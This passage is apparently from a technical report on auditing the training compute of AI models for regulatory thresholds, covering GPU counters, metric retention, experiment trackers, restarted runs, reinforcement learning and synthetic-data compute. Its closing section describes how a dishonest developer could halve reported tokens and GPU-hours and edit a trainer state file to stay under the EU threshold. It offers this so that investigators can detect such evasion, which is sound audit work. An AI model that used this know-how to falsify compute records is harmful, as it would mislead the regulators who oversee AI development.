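If half the FLOP on an H100 were 16-bit and half were FP8, the effective peak would be 1,319 TFLOP/s. A simple average of the two peaks gives 1,484 TFLOP/s, which is too high because the chip spends only a third of its time on the FP8 half. With the effective peak, the example run comes to 1.2×10^24 FLOP.

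The format can also change during a run. NVIDIA's engineers switched the 6,144-GPU run from a mixture of 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers to 16-bit alone while they were looking for bugs. Each GPU's FLOP/s barely changed, but MFU and OFU both rose because the peak was lower. An investigator who found only the original configuration and multiplied the utilisation in those periods by its higher peak would overstate the compute.

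When the mix of formats is unknown, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak throughput of the smallest format. This can only overstate the total, so it gives an upper bound but may be a poor estimate. In the example, it would give 1.7×10^24 FLOP, one and a half times the true figure.

A published MFU also means little without the peak used to calculate it. If the software divided by 989 TFLOP/s and the investigator multiplies by 1,978 TFLOP/s, the estimated total doubles. It is better to ask for FLOP/s directly.

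### Work that only the counters include

Counters record all the arithmetic that the tensor cores do, including recomputed activations, which the European Commission and some others exclude from the total. Pedersen and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter model for generating images and video had an MFU of 26% and an OFU of 34%. The training software had not counted the extra forward pass that recomputation required. When the team included it, MFU rose to 33%.

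The 33% figure better measures how hard the GPUs worked, but the original 26% was right for the Commission's purposes. An investigator who had only the OFU could approximate the 26% by subtracting the quarter of it that full recomputation accounts for, which turns 34% into 25.5%. The same adjustment reduces the 1,024-GPU example from 8.7×10^23 to 6.5×10^23 FLOP.

A quarter is too much to subtract if the team recomputed only some layers, as Gnani did. The training configuration should show which layers were recomputed. Without it, the investigator can state a range from no recomputation to full recomputation, but the upper end will be a third higher than the lower.

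Counters also include repeated steps and any evaluation run on the same GPUs. Job records and training logs can show when these happened, so the investigator can subtract what the relevant rule excludes. MFU from the training log usually omits this work. This difference and padding are why OFU should normally be a little higher than a correct MFU. An OFU well below MFU suggests that the software has overcounted.

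### How long the readings last

The chip's counters accumulate continuously, so they don't miss short bursts of activity. However, *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) notes that software can't retrieve the raw counts, only averages between two moments. The chip keeps no total for an investigator to read later, so these averages are available only if someone collected them during the run.

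Operators may not have recorded tensor core activity. In NVIDIA's Run:ai, software for managing GPU clusters, it is an advanced metric that administrators have to enable, according to *GPU Profiling Metrics*. A cluster can therefore have years of GPU utilisation data but no record of tensor activity.

Even when operators collected the readings, they often deleted them long before an investigator arrived. Many clusters use Prometheus, an open-source monitoring database. Prometheus' *Storage* describes its default limits. A managed version from Google Cloud and an add-on called Thanos keep readings for longer. Thanos' *Compactor* describes the add-on's settings. A cluster manager from Red Hat uses Thanos but sets its own defaults.

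| Store | Default retention | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | 15 days | Every reading |
| Google Cloud's managed version | 24 months | Every reading for 1 week, one point a minute for the next 5 weeks, then one every 10 minutes |
| Thanos | No limit | Every reading, with 5-minute summaries added after 40 hours and hourly ones after 10 days |
| Red Hat's cluster manager | 1 year | One reading every 5 minutes |

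Prometheus keeps readings for 15 days by default, so a run of 100 days would have lost the readings for its first 85 days by the time it finished. If the operator also set a limit on disk space, Prometheus deletes the oldest data as soon as it reaches either limit. An investigator should ask for a copy of the metrics at the same time as the trainer state files, because the metrics may disappear first.

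Reducing the detail does less damage than deletion, but it can make average OFU inaccurate. Thanos stores the count, sum, minimum and maximum for each period, which is enough to calculate average tensor activity and average clock speed. OFU is the product of the two at each moment, so multiplying their averages doesn't generally give average OFU.

Suppose a GPU trains for half an hour at 60% activity with its clock at 1,400 MHz, then waits for half an hour at 0% with its clock at 1,830 MHz. Its true OFU for the hour is 23%. The hourly averages are 30% and 1,615 MHz, which give an OFU of 26%, 15% too high. If the clock dropped while the GPU waited, the result would be too low. Operators can avoid this error by calculating OFU as the readings arrive and storing it as a separate series, which can be averaged correctly. Thanos keeps the original readings unless the operator sets a shorter limit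 for them, so they are worth asking for first.

Coarse data is also hard to match to jobs. A ten-minute data point can cover the end of one job and the start of the next. This hardly matters for a 48-hour job, but it does for a string of failed attempts lasting a few minutes each. Infrequent readings also leave gaps. The chip averages tensor activity over at most 30 seconds, so a reading every 5 minutes covers at most a tenth of the run. That is enough for a steady run of several weeks, but a short job may yield only a handful of readings.

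Missing readings and false zeros can also make U too low. NVIDIA's monitoring software returns blank values when an engineer pauses it to use a more detailed profiler, and the pause affects every GPU the service monitors. If collection stops for three hours in a day and the investigator treats the blanks as zeros, U for that day comes out an eighth too low. On some chips, the software can't read all the counters at once, so it reads them in turns, which can produce false zeros when it samples quickly. If the training log shows steps finishing normally while the recorded activity is zero, the zeros are probably false.

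Administrators can also load old data into Prometheus from another system. This may restore readings that the main database has deleted, but it means a timestamp doesn't prove when a reading was recorded.

### Full logs or averages

Erben and colleagues argue that regulators should accept averages instead of logs for every GPU. They suggest that developers report the average number of GPUs taking part, the average utilisation and the total running time. They estimate that some hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, so individual logs would be full of replacements and restarts. The lost detail may matter little, as they cite an estimate that failures every three hours reduced MFU in Llama 3's training by only about 1%.

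The argument is convincing for submitting and reading the logs, but storing them is much less of a burden. Two readings from each of 100,000 GPUs every 30 seconds for 90 days come to about 52 billion values. Prometheus needs one or two bytes for each, so they would take up 50–100 GB, less than a twentieth of one BLOOM checkpoint. A developer can easily report averages and keep the readings in case anyone disputes the averages.

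Simple averages can also misstate a run's compute when the number of GPUs and their utilisation both change. Suppose a run used 8,000 GPUs at 40% of their peak for 30 days, then 16,000 at 25% for another 30. The simple averages are 12,000 GPUs and 32.5%, which overstate the compute by 8%. Weighting by GPU-hours gives an average utilisation of 30% and the correct total. A regulator who accepts averages should therefore ask for utilisation weighted by GPU-hours, separately for each chip type and number format. The regulator should also ask for tensor activity and clock speed, because a developer asked only for "GPU utilisation" could truthfully report 100% even if the chips ran far below their peak.

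## Experiment-tracking databases and restarted runs

An experiment tracker stores training progress alongside clock time, so it is the best place to look for restarts, repeated steps and abandoned branches, which the final step count does not show. Scheduler records show how long each job held its machines, and utilisation metrics show how busy the chips were, but neither shows how far training had got.

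### What a tracker stores

Weights & Biases (W&B), one of the most widely used trackers, keeps its database on its own servers or on the customer's. MLflow is open source, and many companies run it themselves. TensorBoard is simpler: the training program writes files of values, each with a step number and a time, and a viewer draws charts from them. All three organise their data into runs, but a tracker run is one recorded execution of a program. A training run that is started 20 times may appear as 20 tracker runs or as one.

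The software collects some data by itself, but the training code has to supply most of what an investigator needs. W&B's *Overview* and W&B's *Run* give this division:

| Data | How it gets into W&B | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Run ID, start time and final state | Automatically | Matching to scheduler jobs |
| Console output | Automatically | Error messages, and often the checkpoint that the program loaded |
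| GPU utilisation, power and clock speed | Automatically | Showing when the GPUs were busy |
| Code version and uncommitted changes | Only if the user has turned on code saving | Finding the configuration files |
| Model and batch settings | Only if the code passes them in | P; tokens per step |
| Training steps, tokens and speed | Only if the code logs them | D; evidence for U |

W&B reads the hardware every 15 seconds, according to its *System metrics*. The readings for NVIDIA chips don't include tensor core activity, so they can't give OFU unless the team also connected W&B to NVIDIA's monitoring software. They may also cover very few chips. In OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.wandb*, a single process reports to W&B for the whole job. W&B would then normally read only the GPUs on that process's machine, which might be eight out of 1,024.

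The step number in W&B isn't necessarily the training step, because by default it goes up by one each time the code sends data. W&B recommends treating it more like a timestamp, and advises logging only once every several iterations if training is fast. Raj and colleagues logged every tenth step of their 58,084-step main phase, so default numbering would have ended at about 5,800. An investigator should look for a separate series that records the training step or, better, the cumulative number of tokens.

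### Resumed, rewound and deleted runs

When a job restarts, the team can continue the old tracker run or start a new one. W&B's *Resume a run* describes a setting that controls this. With "must" or "allow", W&B adds new data to the existing run if the code gives the same run ID, continuing from the last recorded step. With "never", it does not reuse the ID. Hugging Face's *Trackio documentation* describes the same three options for a newer tracker, where the default is "never", so each restart creates a new run by default.

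When training goes back to an earlier checkpoint but continues logging to the same W&B run, the step count can overstate how far training has got, because W&B doesn't let its step number go down. In the support thread *Resume logging and deleting specific steps*, 2minkyulee describes training a network for 200,000 iterations, finding a mistake in the settings and restarting from iteration 150,000. The code had not supplied step numbers, so W&B carried on counting from 200,000. When training reached iteration 200,000 again, the tracker would have shown 250,000, and using that number for D would have overstated it by 25%.

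Supplying step numbers doesn't solve the problem. W&B's support staff replied that the software ignores an older step number and continues from the last known one, so the second pass may appear under the wrong numbers or leave a gap in the history. According to another thread, *Overwrite previously logged metrics when resuming a run*, W&B blocked overwriting to protect the integrity of the data. Neptune, a rival tracker, raised an error in the same situation, which at least alerted the team, according to its page *X-coordinates (step) must be strictly increasing*.

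Timestamps show any period when the program was running but the tracker recorded nothing. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, usually follows a schedule fixed by the training step, so a sudden jump back to an earlier value marks a restart from an earlier checkpoint.

W&B later added a rewind feature, which cuts a run's history at a chosen step and lets the team log new data under the same run ID (*Rewind a run*). W&B recalculates the run's summary from the new history and keeps only the console output and hardware readings logged after the rewind. It archives the original as a separate run, linked from the "Forked From" field on the overview page. An investigator who exported only the main run would get a continuous history that omits the replaced steps. The feature is still in preview, and W&B usually recommends forking instead, which creates a new run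 from the chosen step.

TensorBoard starts a new file each time the training program starts, so both versions of a repeated step remain on disk. Its viewer may hide the older version, which is a good reason to ask for the files rather than screenshots of the charts.

W&B users can restore a deleted run for only seven days (W&B, *How can I recover deleted runs?*). In MLflow, deleting a run only marks it as deleted, and the data stays until an administrator runs a clean-up command.

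The web database may not be the only copy. W&B first writes its data to a folder on the training machine, and anyone who still has that folder can upload the run again. The folder can also be more complete than the website. In *Wandb resumed offline runs aren't updating when synced*, chulabhaya describes training offline and resuming several times with one run ID. Each session left its own timestamped local folder, but after chulabhaya uploaded them all, only some of the charts on the website included the later sessions. An investigator should ask for both the local folders and the web database.

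### Joining the segments

To rebuild a training run from tracker and scheduler records, an investigator can work through these steps:

1. **Collect every tracker run in the project.** This includes crashed, archived and oddly named ones, because W&B allows several runs to have the same display name. The run ID is the reliable label.
2. **Match each tracker run to a scheduler job.** The job number is the best link, but it isn't in W&B's list of automatically logged data, so it may be only in the console output, the run's name or the settings. Without it, the investigator can use the machine name and start time. Pretraining jobs normally have whole machines to themselves, so only one job can fit. W&B stores start times in universal time, whereas Slurm's sacct normally prints local time, and a difference of an hour or two can point to the wrong job.
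3. **Split or merge the records into run segments.** One job can hold several tracker runs if a script relaunches the program after each crash. One tracker run can also cover several jobs if the team kept resuming it.
4. **Put the segments in order of time and write down the first and last training step of each.** If a segment starts below the point where an earlier one ended, the steps overlap. If it starts above that point, a segment is missing.
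5. **Trace the final model backwards.** The last segment loaded a checkpoint, an earlier segment wrote that checkpoint, and so on back to step 0. Any steps outside this chain left nothing in the final weights.

Suppose a team trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 4,194,304 tokens per step. A machine fails at step 42,600, and the next job resumes from the checkpoint at step 42,000. At step 70,000, the team decides the model has been getting worse, returns to the checkpoint at step 60,000, lowers the learning rate and continues to step 100,000.

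| Segment | Checkpoint loaded | Steps covered | Steps run | Steps behind the final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 1–42,600 | 42,600 | 42,000 |
| B | 42,000 | 42,001–70,000 | 28,000 | 18,000 |
| C | 60,000 | 60,001–100,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | | 110,600 | 100,000 |

The final checkpoint's step counter reads 100,000, which gives 1.26×10^23 FLOP by the architecture formula. The chips actually performed 1.39×10^23 FLOP, because they also ran 600 repeated steps and 10,000 steps on the abandoned branch. A hardware-based estimate should match the larger figure.

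The step count goes backwards in both events, but other records distinguish them. The scheduler's records show that segment A ended with a machine failure, and segment B restarted with the same settings. Someone stopped segment B, and segment C used a different learning rate.

Which total to report depends on the rule in force. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum would leave out the 10,000 abandoned steps, while a rule that counts everything upstream would include them. The 600 repeated steps are harder to classify. The crash wiped out the first version of those steps, so the Commission's rule is most naturally read as counting them once. California's law covers the original training run, which could mean all the work done in it, including both versions. The choice changes the total by 0.6% in this example. The difference could be larger in a run that fails often and saves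 rarely, so the investigator should report both figures in that case.

If the record of segment A were lost, the architecture-based estimate wouldn't change, because segment C would still end at step 100,000. But anyone adding up the time or steps of the surviving segments would miss 39% of the work.

Published lineages can be ambiguous even when they name the branch point. Raj and colleagues list each stage behind their released model. In one stage, a second pass over the fine-tuning data continued from iteration 2,000 of the first pass, and the team exported the result at iteration 2,400. The second pass contributed 400 iterations if the numbering carried on from the first, or 2,400 if it restarted from zero. The list also doesn't show how far the first pass ran beyond iteration 2,000. The tracker's timestamps would resolve both ambiguities.

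### What the Apertus 1.5 records show

Apertus 1.5 is a useful test because its developers published a detailed summary of their tracker data, but not the data itself. They continued pretraining two older Apertus models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, adding images, audio and longer texts. In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) built a table of the production phases from W&B run segments, with a new segment for every Slurm job. Token counts are differences in a cumulative counter, speeds are averages over the longest segment in each phase, and wall time is the sum over all segments.

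The table below condenses theirs. It assumes four GPUs per machine, which reproduces their GPU-hour totals. The last column gives the time each phase would have taken at the published speed.

| Phase | GPUs | Tokens (trillion) | Tokens per second per GPU | Segments | Hours logged | Hours needed at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, stage 1 | 1,024 | 0.81 | 5,474 | 11 | 44 | 40 |
| 8B, stage 2 | 1,024 | 2.80 | 4,899 | 19 | 155 | 155 |
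| 8B, stage 3 | 1,024 | 0.40 | 5,438 | 5 | 21 | 20 |
| 8B, four long-text phases | 1,024 | 0.24 | 712–3,510 | 6 | 45 | 44 |
| 70B, stage 1 | 2,048 | 0.40 | 713 | 21 | 158 | 77 |
| 70B, stage 2 | 2,048 | 1.21 | 562 | 65 | 463 | 292 |
| 70B, stage 3 | 2,048 | 0.40 | 428 | 15 | 113 | 128 |
| 70B, four long-text phases | 2,048 | 0.22 | 119–422 | 29 | 133 | 130 |

An outsider can reconstruct the architecture-based estimate from this. Xu and colleagues also report each GPU's FLOP/s, and dividing that by its tokens per second gives the FLOP per token that their software assumed. For the 70B model's first stage, 325 TFLOP/s divided by 713 tokens per second is 456 billion FLOP per token, about 9% more than 6P. An extra pass for recomputed activations would have raised this to 8P or more, so the count leaves recomputation out. Multiplying by the tokens in each phase gives 1.1×10^24 FLOP for the 70B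 model and 2.5×10^23 for the 8B. These totals cover only the continued pretraining in the table. The Commission's rule would also count the compute used to train the older models.

That total probably includes too much compute for the long-text phases. For the 8B model, the FLOP per token rises from 55 billion at 8,192 tokens to 74, 100, 152 and 254 billion as the sequences grow to 262,144. The increase over 55 billion roughly doubles each time the length does, so the software apparently counted attention across the whole sequence, although the team had blocked attention between packed documents. If the 70B model's long-text phases used no more FLOP per token than its main stages, its total falls to 1.0×10^24, so the uncertainty is under 10%.

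The hardware-based estimate is much less accurate for the 70B model. Multiplying the logged hours of its three main stages by the published FLOP/s gives 1.4×10^24 FLOP, 54% more than the 9.2×10^23 FLOP calculated from the tokens. For the 8B model, the same calculation is only 2% too high. Xu and colleagues explain that the 70B model's speed over all logged time was about 30% below the published rates because of job start-up, saving and loading checkpoints, and stalls before failures.

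That explanation may not cover stage 1, where more than half of the logged time is unaccounted for. Stage 1 may have run on 256 machines instead of 512, though this is a guess. Its speed over all 158 hours would then be 692 tokens per second per GPU, within 3% of the published 713, and the total GPU-hours for the project's logged phases would be about 8% too high. The team got about 750 tokens per second per GPU on 256 machines and kept roughly 90% of that efficiency on 512, which suggests about 675, so the published figure lies between the two. Xu and colleagues also mention having to reorganise saved optimizer states when they moved a run to more machines. The number of machines in each Slurm job would show whether the guess is right.

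In stage 3 the discrepancy goes the other way, with 113 hours logged for work that should have taken 128. Either the longest segment was slower than the others or the logs lack some segments.

An outsider can't rebuild the run's history from the table because it gives no start times, step numbers or restart points for individual segments. The table counts repeated steps once in the tokens but twice in the hours, so the extra hours are mixed in with start-up time and stalls. Checkpoints wouldn't fill all the gaps, because the team kept the optimizer's state only at the end of each phase to save space. This cut an intermediate checkpoint of the 70B model from about 1.2 TB to 132 GB.

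The table is also incomplete. Its segments add up to about 2 million GPU-hours, while Xu and colleagues put the whole project's allocation at 9 million, apparently excluding idle time and use by other projects. The 2 million figure leaves out post-training, evaluation, small-scale experiments and some phases missing from the table. At 16-bit peak speed, 2 million GPU-hours could produce at most about 7×10^24 FLOP, which is under the EU's 10^25 threshold, but 9 million could produce up to 3.2×10^25. These figures therefore can't show that the project stayed below the threshold without evidence of how the other 7 million GPU-hours were used.

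### Logbooks

The team trained the first stage of the 8B model twice, which the paper's text describes but its tracker table doesn't show. In the first attempt, the learning rate was too high, and the launch scripts missed the English web, mathematics and code data because the files were scattered across personal folders. The model got worse at text, so the team discarded the attempt. Xu and colleagues don't report how long the first attempt ran. If it processed all 806 billion tokens planned for the stage, it used 4.4×10^22 FLOP, equal to 17% of the compute of the 8B model's logged phases.

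Free-text notes are the best record of why a run restarted. A database can show that a run stopped at 3 a.m. and resumed from a checkpoint two days older, but usually not why. The reason matters for the compute total because it can show whether the missing steps were lost in a crash, run as an experiment, or part of a branch that the final model later used.

Meta released its 2022 language model OPT-175B with a logbook in which engineers on duty noted hardware faults, restarts and changes to the learning rate when training became unstable. The engineers who trained BLOOM kept similar notes. BLOOM's tracker data would show the run's long stoppages as gaps, but the notes are needed to attribute them to a software bug and full disks.

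BLOOM's tracker and logbook can also be used to check each other. During training, a program uploaded the run's TensorBoard files to a public folder, BigScience's *tr11-176B-logs* (2022). It made 22 uploads on 5 July 2022 and 27 on 6 July, or roughly one an hour. A long break in the uploads should match a stoppage in the chronicles. If it doesn't, either the upload program failed or someone forgot to record the stoppage.

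Logbook entries are written by tired people, often hours after the event, and may read "restarted from last checkpoint" with no step number. An investigator should use logbooks to explain the segments found in other records, not to count segments.

Losing all the clock times is less serious than losing the step count, because the FLOP calculation doesn't use clock times. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models for 5,000 steps of 32 sequences, each 256 tokens long. For the 86-million-parameter model, that is 41 million tokens and 2.1×10^16 FLOP.

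Step times matter more when the 6PD formula doesn't fit a model's design. In *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?*, Shen and Li (2026) trained models that run the same layers repeatedly. They trained one 144-million-parameter model on 537 million tokens in two ways, with a backward pass through either the last four repetitions or the last eight. Backpropagating through four took 82% as long as through eight. 6PD gives the same answer for both runs because P and D are the same, and it leaves out the repetition. An investigator without the training settings would need the step times to tell the two runs apart.

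## Records of reinforcement learning and synthetic data

In pretraining, the text exists before the run starts, so the trainer's token count covers nearly all the arithmetic. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own training text during the run, and the trainer may use only part of it. The writing and scoring usually happen on inference servers, which run a model without training it and keep their own logs. Multiplying the trainer's token count by 6P therefore leaves out the compute used for writing and scoring.

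The last stage of training for Apertus 1.5 70B shows how a trainer's counters can omit most of the answers a model writes. The stage used online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is close to RL and leaves the same kinds of record. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 512 prompts. A 27-billion-parameter judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored all 4,096 answers, and the software kept the best and worst answer to each prompt. A frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage then read the 1,024 kept answers, so that training could penalise the model for drifting too far from that copy. The trainer then updated the weights, and its counters would record one step and 1,024 answers, a quarter of those the model wrote.

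### A formula for each role

Writing, judging and reference passes need only forward passes, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, while training takes 6:

C = 2·P·G + 2·Pⱼ·J + 2·P·R + 6·P·T

G is the number of tokens the model reads and writes when answering, J is the number the judge reads and writes, R is the number the reference model reads, and T is the number the trainer processes. P is the model's active parameter count and Pⱼ is the judge's. The European Commission exempts the compute used to train a judge, but its list of exemptions doesn't include running one, so J probably belongs in the total.

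In the simplest kind of RL, which *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) describes, the model writes several answers to a prompt and the trainer uses all of them. Each token takes 8 FLOP per parameter, 2 for writing and 6 for training, so the trainer's count misses a quarter of the compute. If the trainer uses only one answer in three, writing takes as much compute as training. If it uses one in four, as in the Apertus run, writing takes a third more compute than training.

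| Work | Record that gives the token count | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| Writing answers | Inference servers' token totals, or saved answers | Counting only the answers kept |
| Judging | Judge servers' token totals, or the number of scoring requests and their length | Assuming one request per answer |
| Reference passes | Training configuration | Missing a separate job that ran them in advance |
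| Training | Trainer's token counter | Treating it as the whole total |

A hardware-based estimate needs the scheduler's records for the generation and judging jobs as well as the training jobs. If generation, judging and training all run in one job, its GPU-hours include all three but don't show how much each used.

Inference servers such as SGLang, which the Apertus team used, can usually export running totals of tokens to a monitoring database. These totals restart from zero whenever a server restarts, and the database may delete them within weeks, so an investigator should request them along with the utilisation metrics. The totals can also overstate the work, because a server generating eight answers to one prompt may process the prompt once but count its tokens eight times.

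Logs from the programs that check answers can supply another count of the answers generated. Before its preference training, Apertus 1.5 went through an RL stage in which software checked mathematical answers and ran code against tests. According to Xu and colleagues, these checks ran on a separate cluster without GPUs, so they added no GPU compute. A log of the requests to that cluster would include answers that the trainer never used.

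That log would matter because the trainer skipped any prompt whose eight answers all earned the same reward. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, all eight answers will be right 43% of the time. The share of skipped prompts therefore depends on how hard the problems are, and it changes as the model improves. Xu and colleagues report that the 8B model trained on about a million answers in this stage, but not how many it generated in total.

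### Apertus 1.5's preference training

The 70B model's online DPO stage is small enough to work through in full. It covered 242,688 prompts in 474 steps, with eight answers each, or 1.94 million answers. Prompts and answers could each be up to 2,048 tokens long. Assuming that every prompt and answer reached its limit, and that the servers processed the prompt again for each answer, gives an upper bound:

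| Work | Tokens (billion) | FLOP per token (billion) | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts and writing answers | 7.95 | 140 | 1.11×10^21 |
| Judging | 7.95 | 54 | 0.43×10^21 |
| Reference passes | 1.99 | 140 | 0.28×10^21 |
| Training | 1.99 | 420 | 0.84×10^21 |
| Total | | | 2.7×10^21 |

The trainer accounts for less than a third of the total. The judge's scoring instructions, which are not in the table, would add only a few per cent.

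The hardware gives a looser bound. The run used 128 machines for training and 16 for judging, with four GPUs each, and finished in under 12 hours. That is at most 6,912 GPU-hours, which could perform 2.5×10^22 FLOP at the peak 16-bit rate, nine times the bound from the tokens.

The token bound is 11% of peak, which would be low for pretraining but is normal for RL. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 5–20% for RL and 15–35% for pretraining. Utilisation is lower in RL because the model writes answers one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each token. Training processes thousands of tokens per fetch, so the chip spends more of its time on arithmetic.

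The true figure is probably well below both bounds. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the 70B model's answers averaged about 500 tokens after preference training. If the prompts also averaged 500 tokens, the total would be 6.5×10^20 FLOP, under 3% of what the GPUs could have done in 12 hours. Either the run finished much sooner or the GPUs were idle much of the time.

Online DPO adds little to the model's total compute. Pretraining the original Apertus 70B on 15 trillion tokens took 6.3×10^24 FLOP by the architecture formula, and continued pretraining added about 1.0×10^24, for a total of about 7.3×10^24. The token-based upper bound for online DPO is 0.04% of that total, and the GPUs' peak output is 0.3%. Post-training would have had to use 2.7×10^24 FLOP, about a thousand times the token bound, to push the model over the EU's 10^25 threshold.

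The earlier RL stage, which ran for 180 steps, was probably small too. If each step used about 2,100 answers, as it did for the 8B model, and every answer reached 16,384 tokens, generating the answers and training on them would have taken 3.4×10^21 FLOP, plus whatever the skipped prompts used.

### When generation is nearly everything

For AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, the figures from Erben and colleagues imply that the search behind each move took about 540 times as much compute as training on that position. Training on a position takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so the search must have used roughly 1,600 forward passes per move.

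The difference comes from how much computation goes into producing each training example. A language model that wrote 1,600 answers for every one it trained on would have a similar ratio. An investigator should therefore find the ratio of generated to trained tokens before deciding which records to pursue. If it is one to one, the trainer's records cover most of the work, and a rough allowance for the rest may be enough. If it is a hundred to one, the inference logs matter far more than the trainer's.

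GPU-hours and chip counters include the compute used for the search if the investigator has records for every machine that ran it. The hardware method is therefore a useful safeguard when nobody knows how much text the model discarded.

### Synthetic data made before training

Teams also generate training text in advance, sometimes months before the run that uses it. The finished dataset can contain only a small fraction of the text the models generated. For one Apertus 1.5 dataset of 30,000 conversations, the team generated 12 candidates from each starting text and usually kept only the best. Estimating the generation compute from the dataset's size would therefore give a figure about 12 times too low.

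Judging can be a large part of the work of producing training data, as it was for an earlier preference stage that used a fixed dataset. The team had 24 models answer 259,922 prompts, which produced 6.2 million answers. Another model, Qwen3-235B, scored each answer in four separate requests, for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The team kept the best and worst answer to each prompt, and after filtering, 8% of the answers remained.

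If each prompt and answer together came to 1,000 tokens, the judge's 25 million requests would have taken 1.1×10^21 FLOP, since it uses 22 billion active parameters per token. Writing the answers would have taken between 1.2×10^20 and 4.7×10^20 FLOP. The range is wide because Xu and colleagues list no active parameter count for the largest of the 24 models, which has 675 billion parameters in total. That model accounts for three-quarters of the compute used to write the answers if it uses all its parameters for every token, but its share could be much smaller if it is a mixture-of-experts model.

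Training on the kept answers would have taken 2.1×10^20 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the compute for the whole process. An investigator with only the dataset and the training logs would see no sign of the judging, which took the most compute. The investigator would need the list of models, their active parameter counts, the number of requests to each and the average request length.

The team published the scored answers, so the European Commission's exemption for public synthetic data should cover the compute used to generate them. If the team had kept the answers private, the investigator would have needed usage records for all 24 models.

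### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

Until recently, post-training used so little compute that an investigator could ignore it. Tülu 3 405B, the Allen Institute's post-trained version of Llama 3.1 405B, went through a DPO stage on 150 million tokens. Erben and colleagues estimate that the stage's training and reference passes took about 5×10^20 FLOP, around a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain the base model.

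An estimated 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1 was used after pretraining, which was an early sign of change. Evidence since then, most of it indirect, suggests that the share has grown. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, write that the leading laboratories are focusing on scaling up compute for RL, while pretraining keeps getting more efficient. They don't give a share in the public part of their article.

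Composer 1.5, a model from the AI coding software company Cursor, used more compute in RL than in pretraining its base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing article that cites Cursor's own disclosure. Cursor reportedly scaled up RL 20-fold on the same base model. RL's share can exceed half because there was a great deal of RL or because the base model was fairly small, so this result may not apply to laboratories that pretrain much larger models.

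Experiments on small models suggest why RL's share of compute might rise with budgets. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested different splits of a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. With a small budget, longer pretraining was usually better, because RL could not make up for a weak starting model. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Commercial models are thousands of times larger, so this result is better evidence for the direction of the trend than for the percentages.

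Extrapolating from older models also requires caution. Epoch AI notes that there is little public data on RL scaling and that RL has probably become much more compute-efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3. A laboratory could therefore get the same benefit from less RL compute, or keep RL's share of compute high and get more benefit.

Without a reliable share, pretraining records give only a lower bound on the total. The gap grows quickly:

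| Share of compute outside pretraining | True total ÷ pretraining compute | Pretraining compute at which the total reaches 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 9.5×10^24 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 8.0×10^24 |
| 32% | 1.47 | 6.8×10^24 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 5.0×10^24 |

An estimate based only on pretraining records falls outside the European Commission's 30% margin once other work exceeds 23% of the total compute. The estimated share for R1 is only slightly below that threshold, so for a reasoning model released in 2026, an investigator should assume that the pretraining figure is too low until the RL records show otherwise.

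A published share may also be a share of GPU-hours or spending rather than FLOP. If a company divided its GPU-hours equally between pretraining at 25% utilisation and RL at 12.5%, the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, RL would account for half of the GPU-hours but only a third of the FLOP.

### Text from another company's API

Many developers buy synthetic text from a company that sells access to its models through an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving answers. Erben and colleagues point out that the hardware method can't measure the compute used to generate this text, because the chips belong to someone else. The developer has bills, token counts and perhaps the text itself, but normally doesn't know the model's active parameter count.

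The token count still gives only a range for the compute. Suppose a developer bought 50 billion tokens. Generating them took 10^22 FLOP if the model has 100 billion active parameters and 10^23 if it has a trillion. Even the higher figure is only 1% of the EU's threshold of 10^25. For a total near 10^25 FLOP, uncertainty about the parameter count starts to matter at hundreds of billions of tokens.

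If only the bill survives, the investigator can estimate the number of tokens by dividing the bill by the price per token. Providers usually charge less for tokens the model reads than for tokens it writes, though each takes about the same number of FLOP. For example, $500,000 would buy 50 billion written tokens at $10 per million or 250 billion read tokens at $2 per million, so the lower price gives the upper bound. Some providers also charge for hidden reasoning that the customer never receives, so a count of the saved text can be too low even when the developer kept all of it.

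The cost of renting chips gives another upper bound, which doesn't depend on the model's size. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* uses $1.50 an hour for an A100. At that price, $500,000 pays for 333,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7×10^23 FLOP at the chip's peak 16-bit speed. At 20% utilisation, the top of Epoch AI's range for RL, it pays for 7×10^22 FLOP. This assumes that the provider charged at least what the chips cost. Newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar, so the investigator should use the hardware that was cheapest per FLOP at the time.

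An API bill often covers everything the developer used the API for, including customer service and programming. Separate API keys for each project make it possible to isolate the charges for training data. Otherwise the whole bill is an upper bound on those charges.

For most developers, these bounds will be small enough that no more precise estimate is needed. But for a developer that bought 5 trillion tokens, the range would run from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, and narrowing it would require the provider to disclose the model's active parameter count, at least in confidence to the regulator.

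## Checking the developer's records against outside evidence

Most of the records described so far belong to the developer, whose figure is in doubt. A dishonest developer can produce files that agree perfectly, while an honest developer's files tend to have small discrepancies that an investigator can explain, such as a restart that appears in the scheduler's records but not in the tracker.

Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the architecture formula, 6PD, the run uses 1.8×10^25 FLOP, which takes about 14.4 million H100-hours at 35% utilisation. To stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the company reports half the tokens and half the GPU-hours. The architecture formula and the GPU-hour calculation then both give 9.0×10^24 FLOP. The trainer state file is plain text, so an employee can change its step count to match in seconds.

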